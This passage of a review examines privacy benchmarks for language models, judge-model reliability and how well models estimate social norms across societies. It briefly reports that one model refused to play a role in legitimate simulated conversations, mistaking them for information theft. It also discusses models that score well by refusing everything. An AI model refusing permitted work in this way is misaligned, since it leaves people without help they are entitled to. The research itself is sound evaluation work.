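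Averaging the deltas can also hide disagreement with people, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A model that is 50 points too strict about half the flows and 50 points too lenient about the rest has a mean delta of zero. Two of the Tülu 2 models had mean deltas closer to zero than the others, which Shvartzshnaider and Duddu interpret as better agreement with people, but one of the two was a compressed model whose answers changed a lot with the wording. The mean absolute error would be a better measure of agreement.

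Still, of these tests, the audit was designed with the most care about wording, and few others meet its standard. In their position paper, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu list sensitivity to the prompt and to option order among the issues that earlier work on language models overlooked.

### When one person's data reveals another

*IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice the people affected when someone else shares information. A photograph of a Saudi woman can affect her brothers, for example, and a contact list exposes everybody on it. This dependence of one person's privacy on what others share is called interdependent privacy (IDP).

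The researchers started from scenarios in PrivacyLens, a test of how agents act, and had a language model rewrite them so that the data concerned several people. The 97 scenarios involve data such as group photos, shared calendars and notes an AI tool takes at a meeting. Each has seven sentences. The model under test reads the first six and a vague request to share something, but not the seventh, which states what the data would reveal about the other people.

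The tested model then answers nine questions, each in five wordings. Seven are about the details of the flow, including who else the data concerns. One is about whether the data belongs to several people, and the last is about whether sharing it would be appropriate. Two language models, used as judges, score the answers. They disagreed on 13% of the answers about what the data would reveal, and much less often on most other questions.

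Hussain's group tested eight open models from the 2024 Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Six of them correctly identified the data as belonging to several people more than 90% of the time. They were worse at naming those people. Llama 3.1 70B did best, at about 80%, while the widely used Qwen2.5 72B scored only 61% to 64%.

The two largest Qwen models nevertheless labelled the sharing inappropriate 91% to 96% of the time. Hussain and colleagues suggest that large models can reach the right conclusion without working out all the details. They may be right, but sharing is inappropriate in every scenario, so a model that labelled everything inappropriate would score 100%. To distinguish judgement from caution, the test would need some group photos that everyone is happy to share.

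### A real need and the wrong recipient

In most everyday cases, the person who asks for information both needs it and is entitled to it. Ebead and colleagues separated these two conditions in their simulated conversations. Suppose you are discussing laptops on an online marketplace and somebody asks for your home address:

- In Type I, the person is another shopper. Nothing in the conversation requires your address, and the shopper has no right to it.
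- In Type II, the shopper works for a courier firm, but isn't delivering anything to you.
- In Type III, you have bought a laptop and the shop needs your address to deliver it, but the person asking works in marketing.
- In Type IV, you have bought a laptop and the delivery team asks.

The same model plays both the person who holds the information and the person who wants it, who can keep giving reasons to share it. The main experiments covered home addresses, bank account numbers and national identity numbers. In Type IV, the holder should give their address only to the delivery team. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the holder did the right thing.

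| | Type I | Type II | Type III | Type IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 93 | 41 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81 | 78 | 56 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93 | 78 | 52 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70 | 78 | 33 | 100 |

All four models did worst in Type III, where they gave the information to the wrong person in 44% to 67% of conversations. In one scenario, an online music academy owes a student a refund, and its billing office needs her bank details. A fellow student asks for the details, and she provides them. In the terms of contextual integrity, the models seem to have let the right transmission principle ("because the refund requires it") make up for the wrong recipient.

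The newer Gemini model did somewhat better than the older one in Type III and worse in Types I and II. Each percentage comes from only 27 conversations, three for each of nine scenarios, so small differences mean little. The plausible range for Gemini 2.5 Flash in Type III is about 25% to 59%, and this range ignores the repetition of scenarios. The activities also differ between types, so the recipient's role may not explain the whole gap between Types III and IV.

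The character that the model plays has a large effect too. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash memories of being a trusting person, its score in Type II fell from 93% to 11%. With the memories of a sceptic, it did a little better in Type III, but wrongly refused 5 of the 27 legitimate requests in Type IV. So these figures describe how a model plays a person under pressure, which is not quite the same as its own judgement of the flow. (Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to play at all, even when a university needed a student's bank details to pay a stipend, because it took the exercise for an attempt to steal information.)

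### Telling flows apart and grading them

A model that can tell information flows apart should score higher than one that always refuses, either by rejecting every flow or by withholding the information every time. The table compares the tests on this point.

| Test | Source of labels | Answers | A result | Score for always refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfAIde, Tier 2 | Average of five crowdworkers | Five-point scale | GPT-4: correlation of 0.47 (vignettes) and 0.76 (stories) | Undefined |
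| ConfAIde, Tier 3 | Fixed by design, checked by crowdworkers | Free text | GPT-4: leaks in 22% of scenarios | No leaks |
| CI-Bench, judgement | Researchers | True or false | Smallest Gemini 1.0: near 0.5 at worst | AUC of 0.5 |
| GoldCoin, compliance | Courts | Permit or forbid | Fine-tuning: gains of 8% to 18% | About 18% |
| PrivaCI-Bench, HIPAA | Courts | Permitted, prohibited or not applicable | DeepSeek R1: 89% | About 9% |
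| Privacy bias audit | Crowdworkers, where available | Five-point scale | Opposite ratings from models of different sizes | No single score |
| IDP-Bench, appropriateness | Fixed by design | Yes or no, with reasons | Two largest Qwen2.5 models: 91% to 96% | 100% |
| Ebead and colleagues | Fixed by type of scenario | Share or withhold | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 83% overall | 75% |

A high score on IDP-Bench or a low leak rate in ConfAIde's third tier is therefore weak evidence that a model distinguishes between information flows. Llama 4 Maverick scored 70% overall in the simulated conversations, so it would have scored higher by never sharing any information, although nobody would want an assistant that did this.

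The stronger evidence comes from tests in which a model has to approve some flows and reject others. DeepSeek R1 did this well on the HIPAA cases. In the simulated conversations, all four models usually refused a stranger who had no need for the information and always gave it to the person entitled to it. So recent models can distinguish clear cases, but they are much less reliable when one parameter is right and another is wrong. They seem to misjudge the recipient most often.

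There is much less evidence about grading. Only ConfAIde's first two tiers and the privacy bias audit use graded ratings, and the figures above come from models that were small or several generations old. GPT-4's correlation of 0.76 on the stories suggests that by 2023 a model could put flows in roughly the order that Americans would, if the description was detailed enough. (The workers' nationality is a guess because the researchers didn't collect their backgrounds, but the workers' ratings closely matched those in the American survey.) The best models of 2026 are probably better at grading flows than GPT-4 was, but a yes-or-no test can't measure how much better.

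## Whether a good test score shows knowledge of norms across cultures

In the hardest tier of ConfAIde, GPT-4 leaked the secret in 39% of its meeting summaries. When Shen, Li and Li (2025), in *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, ran that tier on GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models, none of them leaked anything. It is tempting to conclude that these models know people's privacy norms, and even that they could serve users in Doha, Berlin and Chicago equally well. That conclusion depends on five premises:

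1. The label on each test item matches a real norm.
2. The norm holds for people elsewhere, and not only for the people who wrote the test.
3. A yes-or-no label is enough to express the norm.
4. The model would get the same score if someone reworded the items.
5. Where a language model marks the answers, it marks them as people would.

If a premise is false, the model may still know the norms, but its score is no longer good evidence that it does.

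### Statutes, crowds and lists

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that the test labels do not match norms. Their position paper reviews nine works that apply contextual integrity to language models, including ConfAIde, GoldCoin, CI-Bench and PrivacyLens, and concludes that all nine use a substitute for norms.

Some studies use the law to decide what violates privacy. GoldCoin treats a breach of HIPAA as a violation. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reply that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Other studies use the opinions of crowdworkers or the researchers. Several also equate privacy with protecting certain data, either by listing sensitive items such as names and locations or by counting anything the task doesn't require as private.

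The objection to crowds is the hardest to assess. A privacy norm is a shared expectation, so it is hard to see how anyone could discover what people expect without asking them. But it matters what they are asked. According to Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, the 2016 survey that ConfAIde borrowed its vignettes from deliberately asked people for their own preferences, so that the results could be compared with older studies. In another of the nine works, the researchers told eight annotators to judge what the population expects. That is closer to asking about a norm, although eight people's guesses are weak evidence of what a population expects.

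Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also rightly object that none of the nine works carries out the ethical stage of Nissenbaum's theory, so a bad norm could end up as a correct answer. This matters less for whether a model knows the norms, because it can know that a norm exists whether or not the norm is good.

The best defence of the benchmark builders is that anyone can check public laws and surveys. A reader who doubts a label can look up the court's decision for GoldCoin or put the same vignette to new people for ConfAIde. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest that agreement on norms might instead require deliberation among academics, officials and people from industry, which would be slow and harder for outsiders to check. In their own audit of privacy bias, they used ConfAIde's crowd ratings for comparison. They concede that the nine works are not obsolete and that testing for legal compliance or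 users' preferences can be useful, as long as researchers don't present the results as a test of contextual integrity.

Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that an imperfect tool for protecting what people type into chatbots can be worse than none if it makes users careless. Test scores carry the same risk, since a developer whose model scores 95% may stop looking for norms that the test left out. The defence that an imperfect test is better than none therefore holds only for modest claims, such as that a model can apply HIPAA to court cases.

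### Who wrote and rated the items

Most of the labels come from American sources, including all of GoldCoin's and some of PrivaCI-Bench's. PrivacyLens draws on American laws about health, education and finance, on earlier research, and on crowdworkers. Nobody recorded where ConfAIde's crowdworkers lived.

Shen and colleagues are unusually open about the cultural limits of their benchmark, which has more than 400 scenarios about what a robot should do in places such as homes, offices and hospitals. In one, the robot hears a cry for help and sees erratic silhouettes in a neighbouring apartment, and has to choose between alerting the authorities and respecting the neighbours' privacy. Five PhD-level raters from the researchers' own campus judged the possible actions, with instructions to apply American legal and social norms. To limit cultural bias, the researchers preferred questions whose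 answers don't depend strongly on culture, or are broadly similar across major countries. Such questions make up 83% of the dilemmas like the one about the cry for help.

This was a sensible way to stop five Americans from mislabelling other people's norms, but it also removed the items that could have tested a model's knowledge of how norms differ. GPT-5 chose the right action in all of these dilemmas, but it could have done so by applying American norms to every culture.

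*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) contains 1,000 scenarios in which agents work together on tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business. Each scenario has a "vault" of sensitive facts and a list of the few that the task requires. Any other vault fact that appears in a message counts as a leak. For example, an agent that schedules appointments may pass on a patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. By this standard, 27% of the final answers and 69% of the messages between agents contained a leak.

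The standard comes from European, American and Quebec laws that limit data use to what is necessary. It is reasonable for software that handles medical records, but people don't everywhere apply it to each other. In many families, someone who rearranged a grandmother's hospital appointment without mentioning how she was would seem cold. All the scenarios are in English, and El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that communities differ in what they consider sensitive.

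*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) had the most international group of raters, with 599 annotators from more than 20 countries, though all were fluent in English. They compared pairs of answers written by agents and marked which ones leaked information. But most pairs had only two or three annotators. If an annotator from Poland and another from South Africa disagree about an answer, we can't tell whether the disagreement reflects a difference between their countries or only between the two people.

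Translating a privacy test doesn't make it measure each culture's norms. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which government AI institutes tested two models in ten languages, with 148 prompts about privacy. The paper concludes that literal translation is insufficient and that testers should adapt prompts to each culture. But the exercise used one criterion for privacy in every language: the answer must not endorse, enable or encourage the disclosure of private, sensitive information. Even with perfectly adapted prompts, it could show whether a safeguard still works in Malay or Kiswahili, but not whether speakers of those languages consider different things private.

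Scoring rules can also favour one culture's manners. Vij and colleagues note that answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoided direct refusals, which would seem impolite. CI-Bench requires an explicit refusal, so a Japanese version with the same rule would penalise a model for being polite.

Problems appear even in the simpler task of removing identifying details from text. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) extended an American benchmark to Malaysia and found that some tools missed local identifiers, a failure that American data would not have revealed. Unlike ID numbers, most norms have no fixed format that a developer can look up.

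### Three against two

In one PrivacyLens scenario, an assistant drafts a message that asks a childcare support network for advice and includes the children's names. For *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) showed the scenario to five Americans. Three thought naming the children violated privacy norms, and two found it acceptable. A yes-or-no test would record a violation and mark a model wrong for agreeing with the other two.

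Such a label also depends partly on who happens to be asked. Suppose that 60% of a society objects to an information flow and a researcher asks five people at random. At least three will object about 68% of the time, so nearly one panel in three would produce the opposite label. Unanimous panels are better evidence, but they can still miss a minority. If 13% of the society disagrees with everyone else, five random people will all give the majority's answer about half the time.

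In the physical-world benchmark, all five raters agreed on 68% of the dilemmas between privacy and another social norm, and four out of five agreed on the rest. Shen and colleagues' breakdown of results for 11 model versions shows that, when choosing between two actions, all 11 got every unanimous item right and lost points only on items where one rater had dissented. A model that scores 96% may therefore have made a few mistakes, or it may sometimes have sided with the dissenting rater.

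The same raters also scored 108 actions from 1 to 5 for appropriateness. On the actions where people disagreed most, the models' ratings varied much less than the people's. Only five actions had such large disagreement, so this is only weak evidence. Shen and colleagues suggest that it may be best for a model to do nothing when opinion is so divided. That would suit a robot deciding whether to tidy an occupied office, but if people are divided over whether to answer a cry for help, doing nothing sides with those who wouldn't answer.

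### Rewording

Several of the nine works reviewed in the position paper repeated the identical prompt and averaged the answers. Averaging evens out random variation, but not the effect of a particular wording or order of options. The privacy bias audit found this effect to be large, and none of the nine works checked for it.

Shen and colleagues did shuffle the options, and they also presented one task in two formats. The model had to pick out the sensitive object, such as a social security card, from a group of household items. When the items appeared in a plain list of ten, six model versions found the sensitive one 92% of the time on average. When a formal language for robot planning described the same kind of scene, they found it 71% of the time. With 30 items, the figures were 91% and 57%. Part of the drop arose because the formal version also required the model to work out which objects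 were on the table. Still, a useful household robot would need to recognise a private document without someone listing it in plain English.

A model can reasonably answer differently when a question is reworded. Americans in Martin and Nissenbaum's pilot study were stricter about data on "you" than about data on "a person". A fair test of stability would also give the reworded items to people, and count a model's change of answer as an error only if people don't make the same change.

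Results are harder to interpret when the language changes. If a model rates an information flow as acceptable in English and unacceptable in Arabic, its judgments may be unstable, or it may have inferred from the language where the people live. A tester could separate these explanations by naming the same country in both versions. A model that has learned Qatari norms should then give the same answer about Qatar in either language.

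### Judge models

Researchers often use a judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's answers, to decide whether an email or summary written by a model respects privacy. They do this because human reviewers are slow and expensive.

To test how well this works, Wu and colleagues told GPT-5 to be careful about privacy and had it write one response to each of 90 PrivacyLens scenarios. Then 94 people in the United States each rated the responses to five scenarios, giving every response at least five ratings. The raters answered three questions about helpfulness and four about privacy, including whether the response respected privacy norms and whether it respected their own preferences. Five judge models each answered the same questions five times.

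In 78% of ratings, participants said the response mostly or completely complied with privacy norms, and in 83% they said it respected their own preferences. But they often disagreed about the same response. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 among participants, compared with 0.78 among the five judge models. The table shows how consistent each judge was with itself and how well its average ratings correlated with people's.

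| | GPT-5 | Qwen 3 | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across its own five runs (alpha) | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Correlation with people on privacy | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Correlation with people on helpfulness | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The five different models agreed with each other much more than the different people did. The first row is not comparable with the 0.36 for people, because running one model five times is more like asking one person five times.

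In their abstract, Wu and colleagues describe each judge's correlation with users as low. That is true for helpfulness, but on privacy three of the five judges reached 0.60 or more. Even a perfect judge could not have reached 1, because an average of five people who disagree this much is unreliable. If 0.36 is roughly how well one person's ratings predict another's, the reliability of the average is 5 × 0.36 / (1 + 4 × 0.36), or about 0.74. The highest correlation to expect is the square root of that, about 0.86. This estimate is rough because the 0.36 also covers the questions about helpfulness. Compared with 0.86, GPT-5's 0.68 is fairly good.

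The judges did much worse at showing how opinions vary. On whether a response respected privacy norms, at least two participants chose opposite ends of the scale in 30% of the scenarios. GPT-5's five runs did so in 1%, and the other judges' runs never did. Pooling all five judges didn't help much. On the question about personal preferences, Qwen 3 chose "agree" for every scenario while other models were harsher, so the pooled answers had the same spread every time. That spread reflects the choice of models and doesn't show which responses people disagree about.

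Some of the judges' errors were simpler. All five participants noticed that one scenario contained credit card details, but Mistral wrote that it contained no explicitly sensitive information such as financial data. In another scenario, Emily asked for job-hunting tips and the response described someone else's upcoming interview. Four of the five participants saw that this didn't answer her, but all five judges called it helpful in all 25 runs. The fifth participant may have missed the mistake, so some human disagreement may also come from carelessness.

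The best evidence for judge models comes from Tamber and colleagues, who used newer ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Four judges' agreement with each other about which responses leaked something averaged only 0.47. When the researchers gave the judges people's comments on two other responses to the same prompt, agreement rose to 0.71. The researchers also labelled 30 test items themselves. Agreement with those labels was 0.59 for GPT-5.5, unaided, and 0.62 for the human annotators' majority verdict. So a strong judge may predict careful researchers' verdicts about as well as a small panel does. That makes it a reasonable substitute for the panel, but a panel in Riyadh might also have disagreed with the researchers.

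Judges are more reliable when the question has a factual answer. El Yagoubi and colleagues used one to detect whether a message conveyed a protected fact in other words, for example by mentioning treatment for diabetes without giving the diagnostic code. Three judge models agreed at 0.82 to 0.87, and experts who reviewed 100 of the detected leaks put the accuracy at 94%. People in Montreal and Muscat could agree that a message reveals diabetes but disagree about whether it should have. However, El Yagoubi and colleagues calibrated their judge only on English text, and it may perform worse in other languages. In the exercise Vij and colleagues describe, judge and human labels differed by more than 5% in six of the ten languages. For English, the gap was widest on privacy.

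### A brother's request

Suppose a family in Doha shares an assistant that can see everyone's calendars and photographs. A man asks it where his adult sister is this evening. He also asks for the photographs from her weekend away with female friends, in which the women have their hair uncovered. His sister has not said whether the assistant may share either with him.

The entries below are illustrations, not survey results. The grades run from −4 to +4. Women in the family cover their hair in front of men who are not mahram. The family's row gives the average opinion of all its members except the sister.

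| Source of the label | Where she is | Picture of her alone | Picture with her friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Rule of sharing only what the task requires | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| American crowd | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| Gulf family | +2 | +3 | −4 |
| The sister | −3 | +2 | −4 |

HIPAA doesn't govern what relatives learn about each other's evenings. The rule of sharing only what the task requires is hardly more helpful. If the task is to answer a brother who asks where his sister is, it requires sharing her location, and the rule gives no grounds for objecting to the task itself.

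The American crowd might think that an adult should decide for herself who knows where she is. The family might think that a brother shares responsibility for her safety and reputation. He is mahram to her but not to her friends, so he may see her hair but not theirs. If a test treated "photographs" as one information type, the family's +3 and −4 would average to −0.5, and the family would seem barely to mind.

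In this example, the sister agrees with her family about the pictures and with the Americans about her location, so a model that knew both groups' averages perfectly could still get her wrong. If the raters were her parents, her two brothers and herself, the majority label for her location would be "acceptable" by four votes to one. The one vote against would be that of the person whom the information concerns. (Other Gulf families would answer differently, and plenty of American families track each other's phones all day.)

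Suppose a benchmark turns the American grades into three yes-or-no labels, all "no". A model that refuses every request scores 100%, even if it has learned nothing about mahrams. A model that follows the family's norm exactly gives the location and the solo picture but withholds the group picture, so it scores 33%.

### What a better test would need

The labels should come from people who live in the society concerned, as they already do in several recent benchmarks on other subjects. For *ScopeBench* (2026), contributors in each country supplied culture-specific norms, and three annotators checked them. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) covers ten country-language pairs, including the United Arab Emirates in Arabic. For *NormViz* (2026), which uses pairs of contrasting images, the researchers recruited annotators from the relevant country and, where they thought it applicable, of a particular ethnicity,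 such as East Asian for China. A privacy test should probably not select annotators by ethnicity, because members of ethnic minorities live under a country's norms too.

A test should also keep the full distribution of answers, so researchers can compare a model's estimate with it. *ScopeBench* requires a majority of its three annotators to agree. This suits norms that nearly everyone shares, but it would discard contested cases like the brother's request or reduce them to a single answer. The survey should ask people both what their society accepts and what they would mind themselves.

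Estimating the percentage of people who object takes more than five raters per item, but the number needed is feasible. With 100 raters per item, the estimate would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points. Testing 100 items in each of five societies would then take 50,000 ratings. If each person rates 30 items, as in Martin and Nissenbaum's location surveys, the test needs about 1,700 people, fewer than Utz and colleagues surveyed about corona apps.

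A test should include pairs of items that describe the same disclosure in two societies, one that accepts it and one that doesn't. For example, an assistant might tell a user's male colleague the first name of the user's mother. In Chicago this would usually be harmless, but many Saudi men would be ashamed. Researchers would first have to confirm this difference with a survey in both places, or they would only be testing whether the model shares their stereotypes.

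*NormViz* screens its annotators by counting a pair as correct only if both halves are right, and this rule would work well for scoring models too. On matched privacy items whose verdict changes between cultures, a model that always refused would score zero, as would one that applied American norms everywhere. Guessing would score 25%. The test would also need pairs whose verdict stays the same, such as giving a courier the delivery address or posting someone's bank password online. Without them, a model could get every pair right just by reversing its answer whenever the prompt mentioned Riyadh.

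## How well models estimate norms in different societies

Language models can estimate everyday norms in the United States better than most Americans can. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or flirting at a job interview. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of these from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked four models to estimate the average American rating of each scenario, and scored models and people by the average distance between their answers and the Americans' average ratings.

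GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, closer than those of any of the 555 people. The estimates from Gemini 2.5 Pro (off by 0.76), GPT-5 (0.81) and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.87) were each closer than those of at least 98% of the people.

The comparison favours the models, because they were estimating the average while the people were giving their own opinions. Someone who thinks it's fine to curse in church may still know what other Americans think. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, largely answers this objection by comparing six models with 320 people who also estimated American norms. The models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers even when asked for a population average, but their mistakes differed, so averaging many people's guesses helped a lot. Averaging several models'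 guesses hardly helped, because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

For example, all four models in the first study overestimated how accepting Americans are of kissing at the movies. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from fiction and other media, which overemphasise romance in cinemas. Three of the four also greatly underestimated how acceptable people find reading in church, perhaps because people were thinking of hymns and scripture and the models didn't account for these.

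### Ninety societies

Eriksson and colleagues tested whether models can do the same for other countries. They used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations, such as arguing at a party, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. The survey ran from July 2023 to May 2024 in 41 translated versions. Four models estimated each society's average rating for each of the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation.

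| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation across scenarios, within a society | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Correlation across societies, for one scenario | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Spread between societies, as a share of the survey's | 49% | 43% | 47% | 47% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Level offset | −0.32 | −0.64 | −0.19 | −0.44 |

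The first row is similar to the American result, but the second is much worse. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, a post about the survey, points out that people around the world mostly agree about which behaviours are acceptable. A model could therefore do well on the first row by predicting the same ratings for every society. To do well on the second, it would have to know which societies are stricter about, say, singing in a public park.

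Naming a society made little difference to the models' answers. A model's ratings for any one society differed by an average of only about 0.2 points from its mean ratings for all 90 societies, while its estimates were wrong by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

Some of the mismatch comes from noise in the survey, which had a median of 54 ratings for each scenario in each society. Even a perfect model would have reached a correlation of only about 0.90. After correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers, Eriksson and colleagues get correlations of 0.26 to 0.40. The spread of the models' estimates is 47% to 54% of the real spread, after correcting for noise in the survey.

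The negative offsets mean that all four models were too strict on average.

The models also lost much of their lead over individual people. In the average society, Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to the local norm than 82% of respondents, but the other three models beat only 46% to 58%. GPT-5 beat 94% of respondents in one society and 5% in another. As in the first American study, the respondents were giving their own opinions, so the comparison still gives the models an advantage.

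The models' errors were smaller in more developed societies, with correlations between development and error of −0.52 to −0.77. Most of this relationship disappeared once Eriksson and colleagues accounted for the fact that ratings in developed societies were closer to the world average and more spread out across scenarios (as the models' own ratings were). The models captured somewhat more of how individual societies differed from the average in Asia (26% to 44%) than in the West (18% to 29%). They may therefore do well on Western countries mainly because ratings there resemble the models' general pattern of ratings, rather than because they know more about those countries.

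The models were also poor at estimating how norms change. An earlier survey had covered 26 of the societies between 2000 and 2003, so Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the ratings from twenty years ago. Guessing that every behaviour had become more acceptable would have given the right direction of change 56% of the time. Gemini was right 65% of the time, but the other three models were right only 46% to 52% of the time.

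The weak correlations don't seem to result from the survey's use of convenience samples, in which 70% of respondents in the average society were students. The students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and when GPT-5 estimated the ratings of university students instead, its correlation with the students' answers was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for its general estimates. On three questions about values, the samples' averages also correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from nationally representative surveys. Still, if a country's respondents came mostly from one or two universities, some of what looks like a national norm may be specific to those universities.

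### Asking in another language, or naming no country

The figures above come from English prompts. A model might learn about Japanese norms from Japanese text but fail to use that knowledge when prompted in English. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated part of the test in local languages, with 30 scenarios and 16 societies. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the local-language prompts recovered between 22% and 69% of the missing spread.

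A larger spread doesn't always reflect more knowledge, though. In a smaller test with Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, Claude Opus 4.6's estimates showed 41% of the real spread when prompted in English and 80% when prompted in each society's own language, but they followed the real differences no better. The spread also reached 74% when all the prompts were in Turkish, so much of the increase didn't depend on matching the language to the country.

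None of the four models could tell Algeria's norms from Saudi Arabia's. People in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation can't explain why their answers differed. Eriksson and colleagues calculated how much of the difference each model recovered, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. The results were between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic.

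Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the same 13 questions in different languages without naming a country. The questions came from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study and were about whether things like divorce, tax evasion and political violence can be justified. The model's answers differed between languages, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

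The gap between Western countries and the rest of the world was also smaller in the model's answers than in people's, mainly on personal matters such as abortion, homosexuality and casual sex. Nearly all the model's answers on cheating and bribery were disapproving, in nearly every language. On political violence, however, its answers differed more between countries than people's did.

This method can't distinguish countries that share a language. Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia all used Arabic questionnaires, so they got the same estimate. An assistant that guessed its user's norms from the language of the conversation would have the same problem.

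Eriksson and colleagues tested what four models assume when a prompt in English doesn't mention a country. Three of the models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to those it gave for Australia, with the United States second. But the models' answers weren't especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. For each model, at least three other societies' actual norms were closer, and for one model 23 were. By default, then, the models seem to apply their own estimates of American norms rather than the norms Americans reported.

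### From kissing to modesty

The models were much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models had nearly the same strengths and weaknesses.

The survey asked whether someone who disapproved of a behaviour would consider it vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. The models did better on behaviours for which more respondents chose "vulgar", even after accounting for how much societies differ on each scenario. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. For example, a travel guide may warn couples not to kiss in the street but is unlikely to mention local attitudes to newspapers. This explanation is provisional because the survey covered only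 15 behaviours.

These findings concern everyday behaviour, not information flows. None of the scenarios involves telling someone a secret, and the survey didn't vary the sender, the recipient or the transmission principle. The findings probably apply best to modesty, since a couple kissing in a park show their feelings to anyone nearby. The models may therefore estimate fairly well which societies are strict about public displays of affection.

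Estimating the survey's norms accurately wouldn't be enough to handle the photographs and names that worried people in the Gulf. The survey didn't ask about kissing in Kuwait or Saudi Arabia, or about flirting in Kuwait, so the high correlations don't cover some of the places where modesty matters most. A model could also correctly predict that Saudis disapprove of kissing in public and still show a photo of a woman with her hair uncovered to her male cousin.

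*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of moral norms in 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and relied on inaccurate stereotypes elsewhere, especially for the Middle East. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes what seems to be the same research and reports that the models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other nations.

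### Smart speakers in Germany and Singapore

In *Alexa, Do Not Say That in Front of my Boss!* (2026), Warin, Tang and colleagues surveyed 944 smart speaker owners in Germany and Singapore about privacy norms and gave three language models the same scenarios.

Participants named their partner, a friend, a coworker and their boss, and answered questions about how close they were to each. They then imagined their speaker talking at home or at work, with either nobody else or one of these people in the room. For each situation, they chose one of three replies. A medicine reminder, for example, could tell them to take care of themselves (low detail), to take their medication (medium) or to take their antidepressant (high).

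People wanted less detailed replies when someone else could hear. After accounting for how close participants were to the listener, the odds of preferring a more detailed reply were 30% lower with a boss in the room than with a partner, but there was no significant difference between a friend and a partner. It therefore seems right for an assistant to treat "boss" as a category, but for a friend it would need to know how close the user is to that friend.

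The topic mattered even more. Over 60% of people in both countries were happy for the speaker to announce the most detailed version of their bus times, but people were far more guarded about money, health and their social lives.

Some scenarios involved a lie. For example, someone invites you to dinner, you claim to have other plans, and the speaker mentions that your calendar is empty. Participants' odds of wanting more detail were 59% lower in these scenarios than in honest ones. Even the least detailed reply was an interruption, and several Germans wrote that they didn't want the speaker to join in at all.

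Singaporeans generally preferred more detail than Germans. The odds that a German would choose a more detailed reply were 18% lower than a Singaporean's in honest scenarios and 39% lower in deceptive ones. On a questionnaire about privacy in general, however, the Singaporeans were slightly more concerned, so anyone who relied on it to set up the speakers would have got the two countries the wrong way round. (The two samples also differed in other ways. The Singaporeans were more often women and university graduates, and mostly owned Google speakers, while most of the Germans owned Amazon ones.)

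The researchers then gave the scenarios to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and told each model that the user was based in either Singapore or Germany. The models ranked the social settings in broadly the same order as people did, allowing the most detail when the user was alone and the least in front of the boss. They nearly always chose the low-detail reply when the user was lying.

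When the models wrote their own replies, Claude often offered to send a notification to the user's phone instead of speaking, as some participants had also suggested. DeepSeek's wording was less tactful. In front of a colleague, it mentioned the user's "dietary needs" and offered to suggest something healthier.

Statistical tests found no significant difference between any model's choices for the two countries. These tests compare only the overall level of detail, so they could miss changes that cancel out. But the researchers' table of the most common choices shows few changes of any kind. A model's choice was the same for both countries in 123 of 138 comparisons (46 rows for each of the three models). The two groups of people differed in 11 of the 46 rows.

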